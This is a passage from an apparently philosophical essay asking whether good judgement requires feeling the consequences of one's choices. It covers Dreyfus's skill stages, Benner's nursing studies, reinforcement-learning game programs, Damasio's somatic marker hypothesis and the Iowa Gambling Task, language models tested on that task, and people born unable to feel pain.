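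Dreyfus thinks only certain feelings build skill. Enthusiasm, the thrill of victory and the fear of looking foolish are not enough. The learner has to take responsibility for her choices and even brood over them, replaying the game move by move to let it sink in rather than to analyse it. This excludes much of what people mean when they say a decision-maker needs something to lose. For example, a doctor who thinks only about facing a tribunal would not have the feelings Dreyfus requires.

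A player who takes responsibility in this sense believes that her choice of plan caused the loss, and she feels bad about it. She could hold that belief calmly and still know what to change. Dreyfus gives a good reason to think that a learner who always blames the rules will stop improving, but he doesn't show that a learner who calmly blames her own plan would stop too.

Dreyfus considers the objection that he has things backwards, because a beginner needs emotional commitment while an expert can often be cold and rational. He replies that this is "no doubt true", but that only the competent learner has feelings invested in the choice of a plan. This concession fits badly with his own table of the stages, which lists the expert as involved. It also makes his view doubtful support for the claim that exercising judgement requires a felt stake, because an expert who can practise coldly doesn't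 need one in each case. He bases his case about learners largely on research with nurses.

### Benner's nurses

Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, has applied the Dreyfus stages to nursing since the late 1970s. According to Dreyfus, she found that trainees stop developing if they do not accept both joy in work done well and remorse for their mistakes. They eventually burn out trying to keep track of all the rules, or become bored and get worse.

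Benner's first study, described in *Using the Dreyfus Model of Skill Acquisition* (2004), ran from 1978 to 1981 and included 21 paired interviews with newly qualified nurses and the experienced nurses guiding them. She also drew on 51 other experienced nurses, 11 more new graduates and 5 students. In each of her studies, she relied on nurses' accounts of real clinical situations.

*Expertise in Nursing Practice* (1996), by Benner, Tanner and Chesla, is based on the larger study that followed. Between 1988 and 1994 they studied 130 nurses, most of them in intensive care, at eight hospitals. The nurses met three times in groups of four to six to tell stories about recent patients, and the researchers watched 48 of them at work. Teams of readers interpreted the transcripts until they agreed. The researchers concluded that a "skill of involvement" with patients and families seems central to becoming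 an expert nurse.

One of their expert nurses cared for a man with a very weak heart after bypass surgery. She met his family before he came back from the operating theatre. Over the next few days he recovered enough to sit up and talk proudly about his grandson, but then a lung collapsed and his heart failed. His family agreed that doctors should not try to revive him, and seemed to feel guilty for agreeing. The nurse remembered him sitting up in bed, and told them he had recovered as much as his heart allowed. After that they could talk about him, and she thought they felt less guilty.

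She was clearly involved, and the story shows good judgement that no guideline could have supplied. She was sad about a patient and used what she remembered of him, but she does not describe regretting a decision of her own. Benner and colleagues define the skill of involvement as knowing how close or distant to be at critical times, which includes knowing when to hold back. Someone could learn this by seeing how families respond, which is different from learning through remorse.

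The most useful comparison in the study is between two groups of nurses who all had at least five years' experience. Supervisors had picked out 44 as superb and 26 as safe but less than exemplary. Years on the job therefore can't explain the whole difference between them. But the supervisors may have counted warmth towards patients as part of being superb, which would link involvement to expertise partly because of how they chose the nurses. Or nurses may withdraw emotionally because they have stopped improving. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow nurses from the start of their careers and measure their judgement without relying on colleagues' impressions.

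The Dreyfus brothers were also co-investigators on Benner's study from the proposal stage, so it was hardly an independent test of their model. They had built the model itself on descriptions, as *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* makes clear. Benner didn't claim to be running a trial. In *A response by P. Benner to K. Cash* (1996), she tells a critic that her explicit goal was to articulate the knowledge, skill and ethos in nursing practice and to raise new questions. Her work does this well, but it can't show that nurses who felt no remorse would fail to learn.

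### Regular surroundings and good feedback

A rival explanation of expertise does not include remorse. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition goes right, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings the answer to mind from memory. People can develop it if their surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and they get enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler set much the same conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

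Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't say how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified a range of cues, a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a course to teach these cues to new nurses. The experienced nurses' skill can be explained by the fact that sick babies show early signs and nurses soon find out which babies were sick. Dreyfus could say that the nurses learned the cues by being emotionally involved, but this explanation doesn't depend on that.

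Kahneman and Klein also compare whole professions, using a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, astronomers and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they are expert at only some of their tasks.

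How much people suffer over their mistakes does not obviously separate these lists. A stockbroker whose tips fail can lose clients and money, and probably minds a great deal, but minding can't teach him to predict share prices if they already reflect the public information. A grain inspector presumably suffers less over a misgraded sample. So suffering is not sufficient for skill. But Dreyfus said only that it was necessary, and he could reply that good grain inspectors take pride in their work and brood over their errors, which Shanteau's lists can't rule out.

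Emotional involvement can also reinforce bad judgement. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. Each new case must have looked to him like a success. If emotion strengthens whatever seems to have worked, as Dreyfus says, a more emotionally involved physician would have become even more confident in his hunches.

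### Whether feeling makes the lesson last

Dreyfus's best reply is that people may ignore feedback, while a painful result gets their attention and stays with them. Kahneman's early career offers some support. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He learned from the training school's statistics that these assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as convinced that he understood each case. Pain could not have made the interviews more predictive, but it might have made him more modest, and knowing when one can't tell is part of judging well.

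Kahneman and Klein come close to granting this. They write that the experts Klein studied seem less prone to overconfidence, "perhaps in part because of the direct personal risks it poses". They add that people whose professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error appear to know where their expertise ends. Weather forecasters, for example, will say that someone in another place understands the local conditions better. This is the strongest point in favour of consequences in their article. But the three features occur together in these professions, and prompt feedback alone might be enough to keep forecasters modest, since they learn every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right.

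A direct test would give two groups the same practice and feedback, make mistakes painful for only one group, and examine both groups months later. Neither Dreyfus nor Kahneman and Klein report such a test. Studies of regret would need to control for information, because people often feel regret when they find out what the option they rejected would have brought. If they then choose better, they may have learned from that information rather than from the feeling. Damasio's patients offer more direct evidence about what feeling contributes, because they began to make poor choices after brain damage even though they kept their knowledge.

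Feeling probably makes some difference. Kahneman and Klein mention engagement and motivation as factors in how quickly people develop skill. That supports only the weaker claim that caring about results helps people learn.

### Learning from a loss without remorse

Game-playing programs offer a cleaner test than people do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number for the result, and adjusts its estimates. Suppose it puts its chance of winning from a certain backgammon position at 0.50, and then loses. The loss counts as 0. The program moves its estimate some fraction of the way towards the result, and engineers call this fraction the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1:

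new estimate = 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50) = 0.45

A win would count as 1 and raise the estimate to 0.55. Over many games, the estimate ends up fluctuating around the share of games the program wins from that position. The program can also learn before a game ends. If it moves to a position it rates at 0.70, it can shift its estimate for the earlier position towards 0.70, from 0.50 to 0.52. This is temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1988. Backgammon has too many positions for a program to store an estimate for each, so it uses a neural network, in which a change after one position also alters the estimates for similar ones.

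Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon reached master level at backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself and learning in this way. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a related method, combined with searching ahead, to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and studied no human games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that a successor, AlphaZero, found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Silver led DeepMind's work on these Go programs.

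Dreyfus said that feelings strengthen the perspectives that succeed and inhibit those that fail, and the update does much the same to a program's estimates, using a score of 1 or 0. Engineers can also store old games and train a program on them repeatedly, which is comparable to a person's brooding. TD-Gammon showed no more sign than AlphaGo of suffering when it lost, though some people would call the score itself a stake.

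Dreyfus compared the beginner to a computer that follows rules, and he repeated Haugeland's remark that chess machines don't give a damn about winning. The comparison fits programs whose makers wrote down what makes a position good, but AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate positions from its own games. If skill at Go or chess is a kind of judgement, the acquisition claim is false, at least if it requires the learner to feel the consequences of its mistakes. Dreyfus could still say that "embodied, emotional beings like us" learn only through involvement. That may be right, but we couldn't infer from it what machines can learn.

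Dreyfus could also point to how much less practice people need. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, while Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master. Perhaps feeling is how people learn from so few examples. A painful result might raise the learning rate used in the update. At a rate of 0.5, a single loss would cut the estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

Whether a strong reaction is an advantage depends on how much luck affects the results. Suppose a doctor correctly thinks that patients like hers have a 0.95 chance of doing well after discharge. One in twenty will relapse even if she makes no mistakes. When one does, a learning rate of 0.01 would lower her estimate to about 0.94, which does little harm, but a rate of 0.5 would lower it to below 0.48, and she would start keeping healthy people in hospital. A strong reaction helps her if one case is a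 good guide to the next, as with a clear error that she would otherwise repeat, but she will judge better by reacting less in a field where good decisions often turn out badly.

### Situations with no score

Everyone agrees who has won a game of Go, but it is much less clear how to score the nurse's talk with the dying man's family. She thought the outcome for the patient was bad but that she had still made a difference. Somebody has to decide whether relieving the family's guilt counts as a success, and how much it counts compared with, say, giving them an accurate account of his condition.

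Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't settle this, since feedback can be clear only if people agree on what they are trying to achieve. Emotional involvement may contribute something here that neither explanation covers. *Patient Safety and Quality*, a US handbook for nurses that Hughes edited in 2008, links expert clinical reasoning to emotional access to the concerns of patients and families. The nurse probably saw what this family needed to hear because she cared about them. This kind of caring helps her see what would be a good result for somebody else, and she can have it without having suffered for an earlier mistake. Dreyfus's explanation of how people become expert depends instead on the learner's feelings about her own successes and failures.

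### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn more from less tidy results like these. They complain that developers of language models have relied heavily on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates a system's answer before anyone has acted on it. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. For example, a cookery expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake.

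Their other examples include a health assistant that learns from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor that learns from exam results. They also want these agents to keep learning over months or years. Most systems at the time answered a question and carried little over to the next conversation, so they got no feedback on whether their advice had worked.

The consequences Silver and Sutton have in mind are information about outcomes. They stress that an agent must act and see what its own actions bring about, but they never require the result to be bad for the agent. Pain is on their list of possible signals, and one of their examples is an assistant that improves its advice about medication by asking how much a user's headache hurts. Poor advice lowers the assistant's reward, but it is the user who has the headache. Answerability isn't part of the training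 either. The agent should change its behaviour when it notices that people are worried or dissatisfied, but it does not have to explain itself or make amends.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded on "closed problems" with precisely defined rewards, such as games, but did not extend to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. They propose adding a second network that combines signals such as heart rate and sleep into a reward suited to the user's goal, and adjusts the mixture when the user reports being satisfied or not. However, a user who wants to get fitter might be pleased with a plan that is slowly damaging her knees, and the signals may not show the damage until much later. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world results take time and that their method can't guarantee that an agent will pursue what people want. They present the method as a sketch,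 and their main recent success comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more, using a formal system that could check each one.

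## Damasio's patients: intact knowledge, poor choices

Dreyfus mainly describes people who are still learning. Antonio Damasio studied people who had already learned to run their lives well and then lost part of their emotional life through brain damage. They could still explain what a sensible person would do, but they made ruinous choices. Their cases are probably the best human evidence that judgement requires something to do with feeling as well as knowledge.

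### Elliot before and after surgery

The best-known of these patients is known in the literature as EVR, or Elliot. He was a successful accountant with a family and, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), "a history of prudent and responsible behavior". When he was 35, an operation to remove a brain tumour destroyed much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, on both sides of the brain. Linquist and Bartol describe what followed in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*. Elliot lost his job because he was late and disorganised, then lost several others. He lost his savings in a badly planned business partnership, and his marriage soon ended.

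Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa found little wrong with Elliot's thinking. He scored normally or better on tests of intelligence, memory and social comprehension, and talked about business and finance with above-average understanding. He also did well on hypothetical problems that resembled the situations he was mishandling in life. However, he felt noticeably little emotion.

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) reports the same pattern in other patients with damage to this region. They have trouble planning a working day or a career, and they choose friends and business partners badly. Their logic, language, attention and working memory are normal, and they can still use their social knowledge in the laboratory.

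"Intact knowledge" is a slight exaggeration, however. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 such patients did worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone who can't see that a prospective business partner looks uneasy lacks information as well as feeling.

Elliot's case is a problem for the view that people judge well because they have something to lose. He had a job, savings and a marriage to lose, lost all three, and knew how his choices had turned out. If having real stakes and knowing the results were enough to produce good judgement, his should have improved. One could reply that stakes are necessary but not sufficient, or that a person has nothing at stake in the relevant sense unless he can feel a loss coming. The second reply shifts the focus from the consequences to the feeling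 that signals them, which is the subject of Damasio's theory.

### How a somatic marker works

Consider a man who once lent money to a charming acquaintance and never got it back. Years later, another charming man offers him a business deal. According to the somatic marker hypothesis, roughly the following happens:

1. When he lost the money, his body reacted, for example with a sinking stomach, and his brain registered the change.
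2. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. It stored neither the facts nor the feeling, only the means of bringing the feeling back.
3. The new offer makes him recall relevant facts and picture how the deal might end. At almost the same moment, the stored link reactivates something like the old bodily state.
4. This can happen through a "body loop", in which his stomach really does sink and his brain detects it. It can also happen through an "as if" loop, in which the brain areas that represent the body take on the pattern while the body stays as it was.
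5. The reactivated pattern marks the imagined outcome as bad. If he notices it, it works as an alarm. If he doesn't, it can still bias him against the deal.
6. He drops some options straight away and reasons about the few that remain.

Markers can also be positive and draw a person towards an option. Without any markers, Damasio says, the options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to reason through many combinations of choice and outcome. This takes longer, and the person may fail to use past experience. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient who spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, then immediately accepted the one Damasio suggested. The day before, the same man had driven safely over a patch of ice on which other drivers had panicked and braked. Being unafraid helped him on the ice, but he seems to have needed some feeling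 to stop comparing dates.

Under the hypothesis, feeling the bad consequences of choices is important for learning, since a marker comes from emotions the person has had in similar situations. Having something at stake in the present choice matters much less. The man in the example could feel the same unease while advising a friend about the friend's money. He need not even feel it, because Damasio allows markers to work unconsciously and without any change in the body. So the hypothesis does not support the exercise claim.

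A marker functions as a stored value that lets a chooser discard poor options before examining them. AlphaGo Zero's learned estimates did something similar by steering its search towards promising moves. Damasio's supporters would say that the stored value influences a person's choices because it is felt, and Damasio has since proposed building machines with feelings. But his account of the mechanism leaves open whether something without feelings could do the same job.

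### Four decks of cards

Elliot passed the usual tests, so Damasio's colleagues needed one he would fail. Antoine Bechara and others in Iowa devised the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and chooses cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player knows some decks are worse than others, but doesn't know which ones or that the game ends after 100 cards.

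| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain of $250 |

A player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who took them all from C and D would gain $2,500. The designers expected the penalties to be too irregular for people to work this out exactly, so that players would have to rely on intuition.

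In the first study, from 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients kept preferring the bad ones. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, report that Elliot took the test several times without learning, whereas healthy people improved. In a later version of the game, the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger delayed rewards. Patients did badly at that too, so they were not simply indifferent to losses or greedy for gains. The Iowa group called the patients' condition "myopia for the future".

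In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), Bechara and colleagues then looked for the markers themselves by measuring the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so conductance is a rough measure of emotional arousal. Both groups responded after they won or lost money. After a while, the healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they chose, and more strongly before choosing a bad deck. The patients never developed this earlier response, so their reaction to a loss did not seem to carry over to the next choice.

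In the most famous experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) also stopped the game regularly to ask ten healthy people and six patients what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about which decks were risky by about card 50, and could say clearly which were good and bad by about card 80. But they had started to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing the bad ones, before they had even a hunch. Three of the healthy players chose well without ever reaching a clear understanding, and three of the patients reached one but still chose badly.

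Those last three patients matter most for the dispute about judgement, since they knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But three people are very few to support a general claim that knowledge doesn't lead to good choices without feeling. The healthy players were using imitation banknotes, so they had nothing to lose beyond the game, yet they learned to choose well and their skin responded as though the losses mattered. Perhaps wanting to win gave them enough of a stake. If so, it takes very little for people to have a stake, and it need not involve any harm.

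### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The Iowa group had asked general questions, such as how the player felt about the game, and people often don't volunteer everything they know. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland repeated the experiment with healthy people. They got the original result with the original questions, but when they asked more detailed ones, they found that most players already knew a good deal about the decks at the stage where Bechara's group had judged that they knew nothing. Players could report the best strategy more reliably than they followed it.

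This weakens the claim that a bodily signal steers people before they know anything. If a player already believes that deck B is bad, that belief may be what makes her sweat when she reaches for it. Decks A and B also involve the largest sums, so a player might sweat before choosing them because a lot of money is about to change hands, even if she hasn't marked them as bad.

The Iowa group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They said their hypothesis was about whether an emotional signal is present, and did not require players to be ignorant. They also asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat, if knowledge causes sweating. This is a fair question, since Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin responses. But it doesn't restore the original claim about timing, and it relies on the same handful of patients.

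Maia and McClelland's healthy players also knew the better strategy more often than they followed it, which suggests that acting against one's knowledge isn't peculiar to people who lack markers. The patients may have had a severe form of a common failing. Bechara and colleagues welcomed the finding, because they think emotion explains much of the gap between knowing and doing. But healthy people presumably have markers and still fall short, so markers can't be the whole explanation.

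### Changing a first impression

Another explanation relies less on emotion and more on the order of the cards. In the original game, decks A and B give large gains before the heavy losses build up, so players come to prefer them and then have to change their minds. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and some patients with ventromedial damage are bad at it even in very simple tasks. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the decks so that the heavy losses came early and players had no misleading first impression to overcome. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

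If the patients can weigh large losses against small gains when the losses come first, they do not seem to be blind to the future. They may instead have trouble giving up a preference that was once rewarded. That would also fit Elliot fairly well, since he kept on with plans that had gone wrong.

Bechara and colleagues replied to the general idea, which Maia and McClelland had also raised. They pointed out that many of their patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the rule for matching cards changes without warning and the player has to notice. They also argued that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon a choice that used to be rewarded, and that this signal is emotional and therefore a somatic marker. The first reply is based on evidence, but the second comes close to making the hypothesis true by definition, because almost any process that changes a preference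 could count as a marker.

In their reply, they note that the patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. The psychologist Julie Stout fitted a mathematical model to the patients' choices and concluded that they were guided by the latest result rather than by everything that had happened so far. Nine cards in ten from deck B pay $100 with no penalty, so a player who goes by the latest card will nearly always think well of the deck. Feeling may be how healthy people keep an old loss in mind, but a written record of the cards would also do that.

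### Whether the signal comes from the body

If markers are bodily feelings, people who get less feedback from their bodies should play badly. North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal cord injuries at the neck, which cut off much of the brain's information about the body below the injury. These patients played as well as uninjured people. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. Those patients did no worse than healthy people.

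Damasio's "as if" loop can accommodate both results. After decades with a normal body, a person's brain may simulate the sinking stomach without needing the stomach. This may well be true, and other parts of the brain do predict the body's movements. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since normal play by someone whose body cannot respond no longer counts against it. It also matters for the argument about machines, because if the brain can replace the body's response with a learned representation of it, a computer's lack of a stomach does not show that it can't have something equivalent.

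Dunn and colleagues reviewed the evidence and called the hypothesis an elegant theory that "requires additional empirical support to remain tenable". They thought there was reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio named are involved in such decisions. They were much less persuaded that signals from the body cause people to choose well in the gambling task, and noted that simpler theories could explain the results.

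### Which part of a decision goes wrong

Damasio's hypothesis is really several hypotheses, two of which Colombetti (2008) distinguishes in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*. According to the general version, bodily states embody a person's preferences, and nobody can decide anything without them. According to the specific version, bodily states help people decide by anticipating the long-term results of each option. She argues that the gambling task is a poor test of the specific version and that its results don't support the general one, which is so broad that it is hard to say what would refute it.

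Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis. Damasio's group has variously suggested that markers are necessary for deciding or merely helpful, and that they make decisions faster, more accurate or both. The versions also differ over which stage of a decision the markers affect. Linquist and Bartol list five stages: noticing that there is something to decide, thinking of options, working out the reasons for and against each, evaluating them, and acting. They call the middle three the core of decision-making.

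The usual reading of Damasio puts markers in the core stage, but Linquist and Bartol argue that his own early evidence points to the first stage or the last. Elliot had no trouble producing options and foreseeing their results when a psychologist set him a problem, but at home nobody told him that there was a problem. Linquist and Bartol illustrate the first stage with a child who chases a ball into the road and gets a fierce scolding from her mother. The next time her ball rolls away, the memory of the scolding interrupts the game and makes her look for cars. She already knew about cars, but the scolding taught her when to think about them.

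Damasio once considered this explanation. In 1985 he and Paul Eslinger wrote that laboratory problems give a patient all the premises at once, in words, while in life the premises arrive through different senses and at different moments, and he may never put them together. Damasio later dropped the idea. Linquist and Bartol don't claim to have proved it, and they describe the early experiments as inconclusive. But it fits Elliot's mixture of good answers and bad decisions at least as well as the standard account does. It doesn't fit the three patients who chose decks they knew to be bad, since it was clear on every turn of the game that they had a choice to make. Linquist and Bartol would have to place those patients' failure at the last stage, and say that they lacked the motivation to act on what they knew.

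This affects how one should test a machine. The doctor in the discharge example has to notice that her patient's slow answers raise a question. An examiner who describes his slowness in a written case has already done the noticing for the machine. A machine could answer thousands of such cases well and, like Elliot, still fail to notice that a decision is needed when nobody points it out.

### Patients injured in infancy

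Elliot had 35 years to learn from his choices before his operation, so his case can't show what a person needs to develop judgement. People injured as infants are better evidence. In 1999 Damasio's group reported on two young adults who had suffered prefrontal cortex damage before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes and had roughly normal intelligence. As adults they lied and stole, had no realistic plans and showed little remorse. Punishment had made almost no difference to them.

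These two patients also reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mainly in terms of how to avoid punishment, whereas Elliot, like most patients injured as adults, could still say what was right and explain why. In 2014, Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied a larger group and found that people who had suffered ventromedial damage while growing up were more willing than others to approve of breaking a moral rule, or hurting someone, for their own benefit. People injured as adults rejected such actions as firmly as healthy people did.

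This gives the acquisition claim some support. The two young adults had parents who told them right from wrong, so they did not lack information about how their actions turned out. If information were all a child needs, they should have learned. A supporter of the claim can say that they never acquired ordinary moral knowledge because they could not feel the results of their actions in a way that lasted.

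But they had been punished many times, so bearing consequences was not enough for them either. They seem to have been unable to turn the results of their choices into lasting concerns. In most people that process involves feeling, but the injuries don't show whether feeling is essential to it or only accompanies it. Such early damage could also disturb a child's development in other ways. In their moral reasoning, they considered almost nothing except the consequences they might suffer themselves, and this made them worse judges of what to do.

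### Language models at the card table

Language models have now played the gambling task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with 120 people. The models were GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all five. The game lasted 80 rounds, and the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs in case the models had read about the original.

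All five models chose the good decks significantly more often than the people did, and Claude had the highest median score. Most of the models also learned faster. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the choices and concluded that the language models relied more than people on the accumulated record of past results, the opposite of what Stout found in the patients. All except GPT-4o also behaved as if they gave penalties more weight than people did. That pattern did not require losing any money. The human players, who scored lowest, were the only ones with something at stake, a small payment that depended partly on their score.

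The comparison was uneven, however, because in every round the researchers gave each language model a list of its earlier choices and their results. The people saw only the latest result and their running total, and had to remember the rest. The Iowa group designed the game so that players couldn't easily calculate which decks were best, but anyone with a complete list can add up the gains and losses from each deck. Damasio never denied that calculation can replace markers when a chooser has the facts and enough time. So the models' success counts against the claim that choosing well under uncertainty always takes feeling, but it has little bearing on his claim about how people choose without a list.

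The study has other limits. The human players were students with an average age of about 19, from two universities in Xi'an. The researchers checked whether different wordings and settings changed the results, but only with GPT-4o. Changing the payoff table may not have disguised the famous experiment, because the game still has four decks, two of them with high gains and higher losses. The researchers also told the models that they had a choice to make and what the options were, so the study didn't test whether the models would notice on their own that there was a decision to make.

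Li and colleagues also used a betting game in which a good score could differ from good judgement. A coin lies under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets part of the current score on that box's colour. When the split was six to four, people bet cautiously, often about a quarter of their score, and they bet more as the odds improved. The language models nearly always picked the likelier colour but adjusted their bets much less. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% whatever the odds and earned the highest scores.

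Always making the largest bet gives the highest average result, but it is reckless for anyone who gets only one try. The largest bet allowed was 95% of the player's score. A player who makes that bet twice, winning once and losing once, keeps less than 10% of the score (1.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975), while one who bets 25% each time keeps about 94%. Someone who could be ruined therefore has a clear reason to bet less when the odds are close to even. A concern to avoid ruin improves judgement here, and an engineer can write that concern into a model's goal even if the model has nothing to lose. The models in this test were playing for points, and nobody had told them that going broke was worse than its effect on their average score.

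### Adding an emotional signal to a small model

Even if language models can play well without feelings, something like a marker might still help them. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models write an imagined scene that evoked an emotion such as anger or sadness, then play the gambling task with the scene still in the conversation. On average, this made no significant difference to their choices. Anger had effects only in some settings. One small model settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier after writing an angry scene, while a larger one took longer to settle. Damasio's markers belong to particular options, but an angry scene contains no information about the decks, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of mood and provides little evidence about markers.

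In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), Jared Glover of CapSen Robotics came closer to Damasio's idea. He used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Building on work that had found emotion-like states in a much larger model, he identified 310 features of Gemma's internal activity that appeared when it processed emotional text but not neutral text. He recorded the pattern these features formed while the model processed a description of an experience. When the model later faced a related choice, he added part of that pattern back into its activity. He calls this signal an "echo".

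He also replaced the four decks with a simpler choice between two paths. Earlier travellers had met with injuries, broken equipment and delays on the blue path but had arrived safely on the red one. Gemma is strongly biased towards the colour blue and whichever option comes first, so choosing well meant going against these biases. Glover collected 40 valid answers in each of four conditions. The model chose the red path 20% of the time with no memory of the paths, 22% with the echo alone, 52% with a written summary of what had happened on each path, and 80% with both the summary and the echo.

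Glover compares the model that had only the summary to Damasio's patients, who know which option is bad and choose it anyway. His figures suggest a narrower explanation. Half the answers came from trials that listed the blue path first. In those, the model chose well 10% of the time with the summary and 70% with the echo added. The overall percentages imply that when the red path came first, it chose well about 95% of the time with the summary alone and about 90% with both. So the echo helped only where the model's habit of picking blue and its habit of picking the first option favoured the same path. There it helped the model act on what it had been told despite a strong bias. That is a little like the last of Linquist and Bartol's five stages, but Elliot's trouble was not a preference for the first option listed.

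It is also unclear whether the emotional content of the signal mattered. None of the four conditions combined the summary with an equally strong signal unrelated to emotion, which might also have made the model depart from its usual choices. Glover tried a range of strengths and used one at which the echo changed decisions, but at that strength about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. The model made a single choice between two described paths, whereas players of the original game have to discover the payoffs over 100 cards. No independent group appears to have replicated the result, and a larger model might not need the help.

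Even taken at face value, the experiment separates having a marker from having borne the consequences, which Damasio's theory joins. People's markers come from what happened to them, but Gemma's came from text about injuries and delays that other travellers had suffered, and the model had lost nothing on either path.

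## People who judge what they have never lived through

People also judge things that have only ever happened to others. If the acquisition claim holds within each field, they should do this badly. Congenital insensitivity to pain makes a good test, because people with the condition have never felt pain from a cut, a burn or a broken bone. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a GeneReviews reference article for doctors, estimates that about one person in a million has it. Most children learn what hurts by getting hurt. If that were the only way to learn it, people with this condition could not tell how much an injury hurts somebody else.

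### Rating other people's pain

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 of these patients with a large group of healthy people. The patients did not wince or pull away from pinpricks, hard pressure, or skin contact at 0 or 50 degrees Celsius (The Neurocritic, *Misery and Empathy*, 2006). In the first of three main tasks, they read about events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt another person. In another, they judged pain from people's faces. They also watched clips of accidents, such as a boxer badly spraining an ankle, and rated the victim's pain on the same scale without seeing the victim's face or hearing a cry.

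The patients rated the written events much as healthy people did and were about as ready to see pain in a face. But their ratings of the accident clips were significantly lower and more varied, and the clips upset them less.

A healthy viewer who has fallen off a bicycle can use the memory to judge a gymnast's fall. A patient who feels no pain may have fallen off a bicycle too, but he remembers that it didn't hurt. He has to correct for that misleading memory with what other people have told him or shown on their faces. So he may underrate the fall because he has the wrong information, rather than because he has not suffered. Researchers could check this by telling patients after each clip how much the victim said it hurt, then testing them on new clips. If their ratings rose to the healthy viewers' level, they would have learned to judge pain without feeling any. Healthy viewers may also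 have overrated some of the falls, since nobody compared their ratings with what the victims felt.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also judged other people's pain to be greater. Danziger and colleagues found no such link among healthy people. They concluded that people don't necessarily need a normal experience of pain to recognise it in others, but that people who lack that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain unless they are empathic enough. Empathic patients may draw on other kinds of distress they have felt, or they may have paid more attention over the years to what hurts their friends.

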